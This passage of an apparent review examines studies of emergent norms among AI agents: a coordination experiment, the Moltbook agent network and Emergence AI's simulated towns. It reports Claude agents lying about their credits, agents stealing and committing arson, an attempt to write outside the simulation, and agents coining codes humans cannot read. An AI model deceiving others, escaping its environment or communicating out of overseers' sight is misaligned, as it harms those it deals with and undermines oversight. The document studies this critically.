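- a dividend for choosing the same position as neighbours.

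If *g* is the increase in reward per position, the reward at the peak is 12*g*. Qian tested three values of *g* with each of three control bonuses, running each combination eight times, for 72 runs in all. The theory under test assumed that agents would remain spread out, and predicted that increasing the bonus would move their average position smoothly towards the target.

In every run, the agents' positions varied too little to pass the theory's test. Positions chosen evenly from 0 to 15 have a variance of 21.25, and the test required a quarter of that, 5.31. The largest variance in any run was 4.85, and the median was zero. If a single agent had stayed at one end of the range from 0 to 12 while the other 19 stayed at the opposite end, the variance would have been 6.84, which is higher than in any run.

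The average final position jumped from one end to the other:

| Control bonus | Peak reward 3 | Peak reward 8.4 | Peak reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

Wherever the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents went to position 0 in all eight runs. Most groups finished near position 12 where the peak reward was larger.

Three of the averages are lower than the rest of their group because a few runs ended elsewhere. In these combinations, the peak reward was only 33 to 50 per cent larger than the bonus. The final average positions in their eight runs were:

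| Run | Bonus 2, peak 3 | Bonus 6, peak 8.4 | Bonus 18, peak 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The runs in each row share a random seed, the number that fixes a run's random draws. The sixth seed led to the target in every run in its row, and the results in most other rows also match closely. Qian suggests that random variation early in a run can determine which end a group reaches. But the seed didn't control the model's own choices, which varied from run to run, so the matches probably come from something the seed fixed in advance, perhaps the starting positions or the shuffled labels that each agent saw. Chance still had some influence. When Qian raised the bonus from 6 to 6.5 with a peak of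 8.4, the sixth run ended at position 12, even though the target had become more attractive.

### Did the agents simply choose the best-paid position?

Most of these results, including the loss of diversity, the jump and the lack of response elsewhere, can be explained without a special theory of populations. The agents knew the payoffs, and a simple program that picks the largest number in a table would also send them all to the same place. It would switch from 12 to 0 as soon as the bonus exceeded the peak reward, and ignore any smaller change.

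Qian's earlier attempt with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fits this explanation. Its agents stayed spread almost evenly across the same 16 positions whatever the payoffs, apparently because, unlike Opus 4.8, they could not use the payoff information.

If agents had simply chosen the best-paid position, groups would not have settled on 10, 13 or nearly 15, and agents in the sixth run would not have preferred the target. The dividend may explain some of these results. Once everyone is at position 10, an agent that moves to 12 alone gains 2*g* but loses the dividend. Qian makes this argument, and it works for moves between adjacent positions with a dividend of 1 and the two smaller values of *g*. But with *g* = 2, moving from 10 to 12 gains 4, and some groups still stayed near 10. In the sixth run with a peak of 24, agents at the target could have gained 6 by moving. A dividend of 1 cannot offset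 that gain unless agents receive it for each of several neighbours.

When a game has several Nash equilibria, as the driving game does, payoffs alone cannot determine which one a group reaches. The group's starting arrangement and early moves also matter. Agents' best choices therefore explain the large pattern across the table, but not the differences between runs with the same payoffs.

Qian concludes more broadly that interventions on such populations either switch them to a different attractor or do nothing. That may be more true of these payoffs than of agent populations in general. The bonus raised the reward for position 0 and left the other rewards unchanged. If each extra point had instead moved the peak reward one position closer to the target, even agents that always chose the position with the highest reward would have moved gradually.

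The results also don't show that reducing a bad incentive works better than increasing control. In a follow-up that Qian labels exploratory, the extra half point of bonus failed to move groups to the target, while lowering *g* from 0.7 to 0.2 moved all eight. But lowering *g* cut the peak reward by 6 points, from 8.4 to 2.4. A fair comparison would raise the bonus by 6 points instead of half a point, which would also have taken it past the peak.

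### A sudden switch need not be hard to reverse

A sudden switch and resistance to reversal are separate properties. For example, agents that always choose the best-paid position switch when the bonus rises above the peak reward and switch back when it falls below it. Small changes in the bonus far from that point have no effect, but reversing the switch takes no larger a change than causing it did. Hysteresis requires the group to switch at one point as the bonus rises and at a different point as it falls. Ecologists look for this difference, among other things, when they test for alternative stable states.

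Qian kept the payoffs fixed within each run, so the experiment cannot show whether these groups have hysteresis. The dividend gives a reason to expect it. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by leaving its group, and the peak reward is 8.4. A group at position 12 should stay until the bonus exceeds 9.4, because below that an agent would not gain by leaving alone. Once at position 0, the group should stay until the bonus falls below 7.4. Between those values, either position can last, so a manager who raised the bonus to 9.5 could later lower it by 2 points per agent and still keep the group at position 0.

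To test this, Qian could raise and lower the bonus within one continuing group. If the group switched at bonuses of about 9.4 and 7.4, the payoffs would explain the hysteresis. A wider gap would suggest something beyond the payoffs, such as the tendency to stick with an earlier answer, which Kumaran and colleagues measured.

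## Moltbook: did a public network of agents form norms?

Moltbook is a public social network whose members are AI agents. Thousands of people connected their own agents to it, with private instructions. Qian chose the model, the payoffs and the number of rounds, and could rerun the experiment with one of them changed. Nobody can control or rerun Moltbook in this way, but it does show what agents do outside a laboratory. Researchers disagree about whether the agents developed norms there.

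### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that resembles Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topical communities called "submolts", comment on posts and vote them up or down. People are supposed to watch without taking part. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports that owners registered over a million agents in the first week, but the archive's first 78 days include posts from only 175,886 agents.

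Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* how an agent takes part in Moltbook. Its owner runs OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent working in the background, and installs a text file of instructions from Moltbook. Agents on Moltbook share these instructions, which tell them to fetch a checklist from its server, originally every four hours and from 5 February every 30 minutes. Each agent then works through the checklist: it looks at the feed and may comment or post.

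It is hard to tell how much people direct the agents. An owner writes the file that sets an agent's personality, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that behaviour depends mostly on this file rather than on social feedback. An owner can also tell the agent what to post. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ning Li that used the timing of activity to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour, and found that people had started many of the site's viral episodes. Outsiders may have interfered too, since *When Agents Talk* (2026) cites a news report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public posts alone cannot determine how far agents act on their own.

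Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026. Gautam and colleagues found no visible change in the volume of posts around that date, and agents were still posting in early May, when the longest of the studies below ends.

### Five studies, five kinds of evidence

Feng and colleagues report that agents respond to rewards, converge on community norms and enforce them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, find that agents hardly adapt to one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has the structure of a social network but little of the social behaviour. Two other studies are narrower. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examine replies to posts that contain instructions, and Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, ask why submolts come to sound different.

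| Study | Period (2026) | Posts analysed | Evidence sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manik and Wang | first weeks | 39,026 | words of caution in replies | more of them after instructions |
| Li, Li and Zhou | launch to 8 Feb | 290,251 | agents changing what they write | no clear change |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 Jan to 28 Feb | 1,044,201 | shared formats, complaints, reactions to upvotes | all three present |
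| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 Jan to 9 Mar | 1,312,238 | conversation, voting, topical focus | very little |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 27 Jan to 6 May | 377,018 | submolts growing more alike inside | in some, through sorting |

Several of these results can be true together, because the researchers use "norm" and "social" for different things.

### Shared formats and complaints about spam

Feng and colleagues define a norm as a post format specific to a community, such as listing the item, price and condition in every marketplace post. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 submolts and gave a language model the ten most typical posts from each group. The model classified at least one group as having a clear format in 130 of the submolts.

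The model agreed almost perfectly with a simple program that detects posts for "mbc-20", a scheme for creating ("minting") crypto tokens by posting a fixed line of code. So the model reliably detects whether posts look alike, but a shared format is not necessarily a norm. Ten matching posts could all come from one agent that repeats itself, and agents that mint tokens presumably use the fixed line because the scheme ignores anything else. The test also pools all the posts in a submolt, so it cannot show agents converging on a format over time.

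The evidence for enforcement concerns a different rule. Minting posts flooded the site, and Feng and colleagues looked for reactions in submolts unrelated to crypto. They found 886 posts about the minting, and 305 of them were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Some of the complaints came from submolts that the minting had never reached.

A complaint is better evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense than a shared format, because it expresses a view about what others ought to do. But these agents were objecting to spam, and nobody tested whether agents object when a post breaks a submolt's own format. There are also few complaints compared with the roughly 600,000 minting posts in the data, and there is no evidence that they made any agent stop. A language model might well complain about a feed full of code even if it had never interacted with another agent, because its training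 text contains many complaints about spam.

### Warnings about instructions

Manik and Wang looked for norm enforcement in replies. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained any word or phrase from a list that includes "do", "use", "run", "should" and "how to". By this measure, 7,173 of the 39,026 posts, or 18.4 per cent, contained instructions to act. They then searched 5,712 comments for cautionary wording such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Most comments were neutral, but cautions made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than to other posts. They show the size of this difference only in a chart. Endorsements were slightly less common after action-inducing posts, and insults were rare after both kinds of post.

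The word list does not measure risk, although the paper describes the posts as potentially risky. It counts "You should read more poetry" as action-inducing but misses a link to harmful code if no listed word appears with it. The difference in replies could also come from the posts' subject matter. Posts about computer security often contain words like "run" and "use", and replies to them are likely to mention what is unsafe.

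Even if Moltbook's agents do tend to warn others, that tendency may not have developed there, because developers train language models to be careful with instructions from strangers. Researchers could test this by showing the same posts to agents that have never used the site and counting how often they reply with a warning. Only a higher rate among Moltbook's agents would suggest that they had learned the behaviour from one another.

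### Do agents change after joining in?

Li, Li and Zhou set a stricter standard. They define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour that sustained interaction causes, beyond the drift that would have happened anyway. They turned posts into embeddings, as Ko and Geiping did with debates, and ran three tests:

- **Drift.** They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half. The later half was as likely to be further from the site's average post as closer to it.
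- **Feedback.** They took ten posts by one agent, found the most and least upvoted, and checked whether its next ten moved towards the popular ones. The result looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random.
- **Contact.** They compared 20 posts from before an agent commented on another agent's post with 20 from afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to random posts from the same day.

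They also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

The comparisons with shuffled scores and random posts make this the most careful of the studies, but its tests could miss some kinds of norm. The first test measures movement towards the average of the whole site, so it could miss a norm that belongs to a single submolt. The third test needs 40 posts by the same agent, but the average author in the data had written between seven and eight, so it covers only the heaviest posters, which may be the least responsive. The data also stop after less than two weeks.

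Feng and colleagues measured how much agents post, not what they write, which may explain why their finding seems to contradict the feedback result. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60 per cent for the agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval) and about 35 per cent for those with little.

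If upvotes had no effect, an agent's best post would fall at a random place in its history. The average share of posts written after the best one would then be a third for agents with three posts and 49.5 per cent for agents with 100. Much of the range that Feng and colleagues found could therefore arise without any response to rewards. Only the most popular agents clearly exceed these averages, and their best posts may have come early, when fewer posts competed for votes.

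Feng and colleagues also found that an agent's posts became less like its profile after its most upvoted post, with average similarity falling from 0.345 to 0.256. They interpret this as an effect of the upvotes. But similarity was falling anyway during agents' first week, and an agent that took up minting after its most upvoted post would show the same drop.

### Conversation by checklist

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million Moltbook posts and found that, as among people, a few agents and posts account for much of the activity, and attention goes to new posts and then fades. Unlike among people, upvotes grow more slowly than the size of the discussion.

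Zerhoudi and colleagues found little exchange within discussions. In 91.4 per cent of threads, the agent that started the thread never commented, and in 85.6 per cent, no comment received a reply. The typical first comment arrived after 55 seconds, and 97.3 per cent of comments had no upvotes. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions between agents were mutual, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found no sign that agents enforced norms, and agents cast 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. This is consistent with the complaints that Feng and colleagues found, because an agent can object in words without voting.

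The checklist may explain much of this. Until about 1 March it did not include upvoting or checking for replies to one's own posts, so an agent that followed it closely would do neither. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to compare agents' behaviour before and after six changes to those files. They conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice.

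Their own figures support this less well than they suggest:

| Change | Reported effect | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on new agents (8 Feb) | first-day actions down 88% | agents may have had no choice, if the server blocked anything over the limit |
| Ban on crypto promotion in the main submolt (14 Feb) | crypto posts there down 83% | their share of posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7% |
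| New checklist (about 1 Mar) | posts down 48% | posts had more than doubled after another change on 25 Feb |

The second row implies that other posts in the main submolt fell by about 79 per cent at the same time, so the ban probably had little effect. The new checklist also made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part went from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that four days of data were too few to show a change, but agents that fetch the checklist every half hour should have had the new version almost at once.

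Any claim about norms still has to account for the files the agents share. If thousands of agents start to behave alike on the day a shared checklist changes, they are probably responding to the checklist. For example, the site's main submolt held 63.4 per cent of all posts, and it was the only one named in the instructions' examples of how to post.

### What the archive can and cannot show

Some disagreements between the studies come from differences in their data. Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February, one day before the largest burst of minting, and exclude posts that had been repeated more than 1,000 times. In their data, 81 per cent of posts have comments, compared with 34 per cent in Feng and colleagues' data and 40 per cent in Zerhoudi and colleagues'. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists another collection that runs from the launch to 9 February and has about 760,000 posts, more than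 twice as many as Li, Li and Zhou analysed.

Gautam and colleagues maintain the Observatory Archive, which lets other researchers check such differences. Their program requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes, so it can collect at most 36,000 a day. The median day in March and April had 20,421, which suggests that the archive is nearly complete for those months. However, they estimate that it captured fewer than a tenth of the posts from 9 February.

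Comments have much larger gaps. Only 23.8 per cent of the posts that should have comments have any in the archive. A researcher can use the archive to find agents objecting to a post, but cannot conclude that nobody objected, because the objection may be missing. This also affects Manik and Wang's study, which used data from an early version of the archive.

Repetition is easier to detect. In 14.3 per cent of posts, the title was one the same agent had used more than once, and 18.5 per cent of comments were exact repeats by the same agent. Removing these would keep one very active agent's output from being mistaken for a style shared by many agents.

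Duplicate accounts are harder to find. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agents to 106,916 accounts on the social network X and concluded that there were no bot farms, because nearly all the accounts controlled a single agent. But 71 per cent of the accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them.

The archive also lacks the agents' private instructions, and it is unclear how much the agents remember. Li, Li and Zhou say they have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have none that lasts between sessions. An agent without lasting memory could imitate the posts in front of it but could not keep a habit from one visit to the next.

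### Sorting or influence

A submolt can become more uniform even if no agent changes what it writes about. Suppose that six of its ten agents write about regulation and the other four write about anything. If those four leave and are replaced by four agents that already write about regulation, the share rises from 60 to 100 per cent. This is called sorting, whereas influence would mean that the original four started to write about regulation because the others did.

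Li, Han and colleagues studied 42 active submolts over 100 days to try to separate changes in how agents post from changes in which agents are posting. Posts became significantly more alike in only 12 submolts, and significantly less alike in eight. The vocabularies of different submolts grew further apart, with average divergence rising from 0.39 to 0.52. In the submolts that had converged overall, agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks showed no significant convergence, which is consistent with the convergence having come from changes in membership.

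Newcomers also seemed to fit in from their first post. The similarity between that post and the submolt it appeared in averaged 0.47, compared with 0.34 for another submolt chosen at random. Agents' public profiles explained only 5.6 per cent of the variation in this similarity, and the gap between the two averages remained for agents with generic profiles. Agents that fitted in better stayed only about two days longer.

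Li, Han and colleagues conclude that agents choose communities that suit them. Their result for long-standing members supports this, but their result for newcomers is ambiguous. An agent can read a submolt before first posting there, and what it reads enters its context, so a first post that fits in may already reflect the community's influence. The submolt's name and description could have the same effect, since an agent posting in a security community will probably write about security. The agent's owner, rather than the agent, may also have chosen the submolt.

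Zerhoudi and colleagues question whether most submolts have a distinct character that could attract agents. Of 863 submolts with enough posts to assess, 92.5 per cent covered nearly all of 13 broad topics, and the one named after chess covered a wide range of subjects but not chess. Li, Han and colleagues studied a much smaller set of busy, long-lasting communities, with a finer measure that can detect differences within a topic.

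### Following the same agents before and after

A better test would compare what an agent writes before it sees a submolt with what it writes after joining. Moltbook's records allow this for only a minority of agents, because 85.6 per cent of those in Feng and colleagues' data took part in a single submolt and have no earlier posts elsewhere. Both sets of posts should also cover similar subjects. Otherwise, a change of subject, such as from cookery to philosophy, will look like a change of style.

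The test also needs agents that did not join, as a comparison. Suppose the similarity of joiners' posts to the submolt rises from 0.34 to 0.40, while that of comparable agents elsewhere rises from 0.34 to 0.38. Only 0.02 of the increase can be due to joining. The researcher would also need to know whether an owner changed an agent's model or instructions during that time. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) recommends statistical methods that compare each agent with itself, checks by human readers, and simulations that vary the prompts, models, memory and rules of interaction.

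Researchers could avoid many of these problems by running their own agents, which they can copy exactly. They would randomly assign two copies of an agent to different real submolts, where each would read and post for a month. Both copies would then write about the same new subject without seeing either feed. If the copies differed only while they could see their submolts, they were imitating the posts they saw. If they still differed afterwards, across many such pairs, each copy would have retained something from its submolt. A word coined in one submolt would be especially easy to trace, because the other copy would have had no chance to learn it.

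## Simulated towns: different societies and shared vocabularies

Researchers who run the agents themselves know every prompt and can read every message, which nobody can do on Moltbook. Emergence AI, a company in New York, runs a simulated town called Emergence World, where ten agents live together for two weeks or more. In May 2026, the company reported on five towns that began alike and ended very differently. A second report, in September, described eight populations whose agents began using expressions of their own.

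### How a town works

The town in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) has more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Its time and weather match New York's, and its agents can read real news and search the internet.

An agent does everything by calling one of over 120 tools. It can write a blog post, hug a neighbour, punch another agent, steal its credits or set fire to a building. The descriptions of the last three tools include a warning that they are crimes, but the program still carries them out. The program also logs what each agent sees and does. Stored memories, summaries of past conversations and a list of relationships go back into the agent's prompt at every turn, so an expression or a grudge can last for days.

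An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging takes credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. It can also accept gifts or steal. Any agent can propose a law, which passes when 70 per cent of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes. A successful proposal can amend the constitution or permanently remove an agent.

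Each agent also has a role that pushes it towards particular behaviour. Anchor, the conflict mediator, is prompted to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontation if necessary. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to "take what you can". Flora, the resource strategist, is told to push for taxes and penalties, and Lovely, the community anchor, is told to create "rituals, traditions, and shared meaning".

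### Five towns with the same start

Four towns each had ten copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and a fifth town mixed all four models. Each run lasted 15 days. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. Akkil and colleagues give crime totals only for the Claude and mixed towns, so the totals for the other three towns come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own post about the experiment.

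| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | few proposals, high approval | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | proposals but no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | most votes of the five, near 55% in favour | 15 |

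The crime figures are approximate. The company's post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, and the paper puts the number of Flora's arson attacks there at 28 in one passage and 56 in another.

Crime rates alone do not explain which agents died. The Gemini and Grok towns each averaged about 45 crimes a day, yet every Gemini agent survived and every Grok agent died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules, but they neglected the actions they needed to survive, and all died within a week.

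The Claude town's 98 per cent, which Akkil and colleagues place in their "rubber-stamp" band, probably overstates how much the agents agreed. Under the voting rule, a proposal passes automatically at its sixth vote in favour, and the town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so the last three agents may often have had no chance to object.

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, but much of the content came from the prompts. Flora, whose role calls for an economy that punishes inaction, proposed a tax on inactive agents, and the starting constitution already described stagnation as a breach of the social contract. It is also unclear whether the measures became norms, because Akkil and colleagues counted new articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them.

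The Claude agents were also less honest than their crime record might suggest. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' pleas for help against the town's record of credits. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town in which an agent claimed to have no credits while it still had some, and no more than seven in any other town. There were far fewer separate episodes, because a single lie told to five agents counts as five cases. The prompts warn against violence, theft and arson, but the versions that Akkil and colleagues reproduce contain no similar warning about lying. The Claude agents may simply have followed the written rules rather than developed a norm against harming one another.

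### How much of this is the model?

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" but don't say how many, and all their figures come from one run per town. They report that the numbers varied between runs but each town's broad course stayed the same.

If so, the model had a strong effect on survival and order in this set-up. The strength of the evidence depends on the missing number of runs. Suppose the model made no difference and towns died out purely by chance. With one Claude town and one Grok town, if only one died out, it would be the Grok town half the time. With five of each, if five died out, all five would be Grok towns only once in 252 times.

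The paper also states that the five towns reached "distinct attractor states", but this depends on the labels, which the researchers chose themselves using a written guide. They labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", which, under the guide, applies only to towns with an intact population, although all ten agents had died. The guide defines "collapse" as having fewer than half of the agents left before the 15 days are up. The Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed towns all meet that definition, which leaves three outcomes instead of five. All the towns also had the same starting conditions, so the experiment can't show whether a model's towns would reach the same state from different starting conditions.

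Even a repeatable difference might not come only from a model's general tendencies. Each prompt tells the agent which model it runs on, so the agent might partly act out descriptions of that model in its training text. Removing that line from the prompts would be an easy way to test this.

### Did agents in the mixed town adopt one another's behaviour?

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The table compares how often each model committed crimes there and in its own town:

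| Model | Crimes per 1,000 actions, own town | Crimes per 1,000 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 53 | 42 |
| Grok | 46 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4 | 5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.4 |

Akkil and colleagues call these changes "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. They suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents.

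The agents' roles are another possible explanation. In the Grok town, the first violence involved Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, Grok ran Blackbox and two agents with technical roles, while Gemini ran Anchor and Flora. The figure for Grok's own town therefore includes two provocative roles that Grok's figure for the mixed town leaves out. Akkil and colleagues point out that Kade, the risk researcher, committed many more crimes when Grok ran it than when Claude did, so the role alone cannot explain the crimes. But that comparison shows only that the models differ. Comparing the same three Grok agents in both towns would better test whether neighbours matter.

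Retaliation could also produce the pattern. In the Grok town, one punch or theft led to another. Even without learning anything from its neighbours, an agent that hits back only when provoked will commit many crimes among agents like itself and few among agents that don't start fights.

The Claude agents' crimes are also weak evidence for the claim in the company's post that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Only one Claude agent, Kade, broke the rules. It threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, all on day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Nobody in the Claude town had burned down a home, so Kade's good behaviour there does not show how it would have reacted to losing its own. Thefts from agents that had done Kade no harm would be stronger evidence of an adopted norm.

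Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues think might reflect growing restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died. The researchers could test whether the survivors had changed by moving Kade, with its memories, to a peaceful town and seeing whether it still stole.

### "The ledger remembers"

The September report concerned language. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, reported that Emergence AI ran eight models for 16 days and that people could not decipher up to half of the messages in some towns. In one town, "cold hands" became the agents' term for independent reviewers. In another, agents used "the ledger remembers" to warn one another that their actions could be held against them later. Baronchelli, who worked on the naming-game experiments, describes both expressions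 in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026). He notes that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. Agents soon used the new terms without explaining them and modelled other terms on some of them.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, traces the ledger phrase to an agent running on a Mistral model and says it was used more than 5,000 times. If all of those uses came from one town of ten agents, each agent used it about 31 times a day on average. Two or three agents could account for most of the total, so the count does not show how widely the phrase spread. Memory could also inflate the count, because a stored phrase may reappear in an agent's prompt at every turn and make the agent more likely to repeat it.

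Baronchelli also points out that each of these populations ran only once. Any difference between two towns could therefore come from their models or from their particular histories. Mistral agents may tend to write solemn phrases about ledgers, or one agent may have happened to write the phrase early on and the others copied it, in which case a second Mistral town would have ended up with a different slogan. Running eight towns on the same Mistral model could separate these explanations. If seven of them produced the ledger phrase, it would mostly reflect the model, whereas eight different slogans would point to local history.

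The roles may also have contributed. If the September towns kept the May roles, each had an agent prompted to create traditions and shared meaning. Such a prompt makes a slogan less surprising, even though it isn't an instruction to coin one.

### Which coined names spread

Famous phrases are a poor guide to how naming usually works, because nobody reports the phrases that failed. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracked both successful and unsuccessful names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts on a public social network, in 40 grid worlds and in eight simulated towns. Agents coined many names in all of these settings, but only a few caught on.

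The proportion of coined names that more than one agent used depends on what counts as a coined name. "Inaction tax", for example, could be a name or an ordinary description. A looser definition would add many candidates that only one agent ever used, so sharing would look rarer.

Most new names could fail to catch on even if nothing is wrong with them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examines 1,201 names that agents gave themselves, typically built from three or four pieces such as "Scout" or "Helper". Only 6 per cent of the pieces were new. Newcomers mostly took pieces from the last thirty names they could see, roughly in proportion to how common each piece was. If six of those thirty names contained "Scout", about one newcomer in five used it.

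Suppose one of the last thirty names contains a new piece. Each newcomer has about a one in thirty chance of copying it, and after thirty more names it is out of view. The chance that nobody copies it in time is (29/30)³⁰, so about 36 per cent of new pieces would disappear without ever being copied, even if all pieces were equally good. The survivors would rise and fall by chance, which Tanaka would call drift.

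Price and colleagues found two regularities that chance alone does not explain. The first is that agents were more likely to adopt a name they had encountered, and adoption was highest near the agent that coined it. Copying could produce this pattern, but agents near the coiner may also be working on the same project and need a name for the same thing. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by hiding the coiner's messages from a random half of its neighbours.

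The second is length. Agents in the towns and on the social network adopted shorter names more often. Shorter names may be easier to reuse, which would give them a consistent advantage of the kind Tanaka calls selection. But agents are also more likely to invent the same short name independently. Two agents might both call a meeting place "the Hub" without either having read the other's messages, and this would look like adoption in the record.

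Usefulness also seems to help names spread. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals, which several agents had to discuss. In one town, a burst of naming followed an attempt to write outside the simulation. This is only one event, but it is consistent with agents coining names when they take on something new.

In follow-up experiments, Price and colleagues gave agents objects with no distinguishing features, so the agents had to make up labels for them. If one tower is red, agents in separate groups may all call it "the red tower" just by describing what they see. With the featureless objects, independent populations settled on different labels. This is much better evidence of convention than a popular phrase in a single town, because it shows that a population could have settled on other labels. By contrast, the Llama 3 populations in the naming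 game chose M in all 40 runs.

### Codes under time pressure

None of these names replaces ordinary language, but agents may go further when long messages put them at a disadvantage. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) describes a scenario in which a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls dangerously ill. A stranger who knows nothing about its anatomy can see the symptoms, while a doctor on the phone knows the treatments but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets sicker the longer they take to communicate.

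*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind this work, found that agents playing the scenario developed codes that people could not understand. This required pressure to be efficient, strong models and a "postmortem" stage in which the agents could agree on conventions.

The last condition lets agents discuss a code afterwards and design it together, as colleagues might agree on a list of abbreviations. Agents in the naming game could not do this with their words. The researchers also gave the agents a reason to be brief, so the codes show what agents do under that pressure. They don't show that agents would drift away from English without it.

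New agents did not need the same conditions to learn an existing code. They learned it just from seeing it in use, so a code could outlast the agents that invented it. Weaker models could also learn codes that only stronger models could create.

Press reports often describe all of this as a new language, but there are at least three different things involved:

| | Invented or reported example | What an outsider needs in order to follow it |
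|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | "mtg 9 lib" for a meeting at nine in the library | the full form of each abbreviation |
| Local slang | "cold hands" for independent reviewers | the local meaning of ordinary words |
| New language | a code with its own parts and rules | the parts and the rules for combining them |

The expressions used in the towns are mostly slang, with some shorthand. Baronchelli stresses that there is no evidence that the Emergence agents created a whole new language or tried to keep their conversations secret. He adds that agents in a real incident in 2026 developed similar shorthand.

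The Veyru codes come closer to a language. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that they were compositional, meaning that the parts of a message determine its meaning. Suppose "ka" means red, "mo" blue, "ti" left and "su" right. An agent that has seen only "kati" and "mosu" can work out that "kasu" means red on the right. It could not do this with a list of fixed abbreviations. Still, a code for symptoms and treatments covers a tiny part of what a human language can express.

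A message that people can't understand may also mean nothing to the agents. In the Veyru scenario, if a team keeps saving the patient with very short messages, those messages must carry real information. The towns have no such check, and Baronchelli describes some of their messages as technical jargon without a clear referent. Researchers could test such a message by scrambling it before delivery and seeing whether the receiving agent acts differently.

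## Ecological tests for stability, history and diversity

Scrambling messages can show that a group's code works, but not that it will last. Ecologists have a similar problem judging whether a lake's condition is stable. Some shallow lakes are clear and full of underwater plants, while others in similar surroundings are murky with algae, and both conditions seem to maintain themselves. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026), in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*, explain that plants keep the water clear by holding down sediment and limiting algae. Dense algae, in turn, block the light that plants need. A murky lake may therefore be in a second stable state, but it may also be receiving more fertiliser from nearby fields or be partway through a slow recovery.

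Ecologists have disagreed for decades about what evidence would show that alternative stable states exist. In 1974 Sutherland called multiple stable points "an undeniable reality" after studying the animals that settle on underwater surfaces, but he could not replicate his results. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) conclude that field observations can only suggest alternative stable states, and that experiments and models are also needed.

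### Four experimental tests

*Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) reviewed 35 experiments and sorted them into four types. The last column below shows how many of each type found alternative states, found none, or were inconclusive.

| Evidence of two stable states | Version for agents | Found / none / inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with different starts stay apart under the same conditions | Fill some groups' memories with Q and others' with M | 6 / 2 / 5 |
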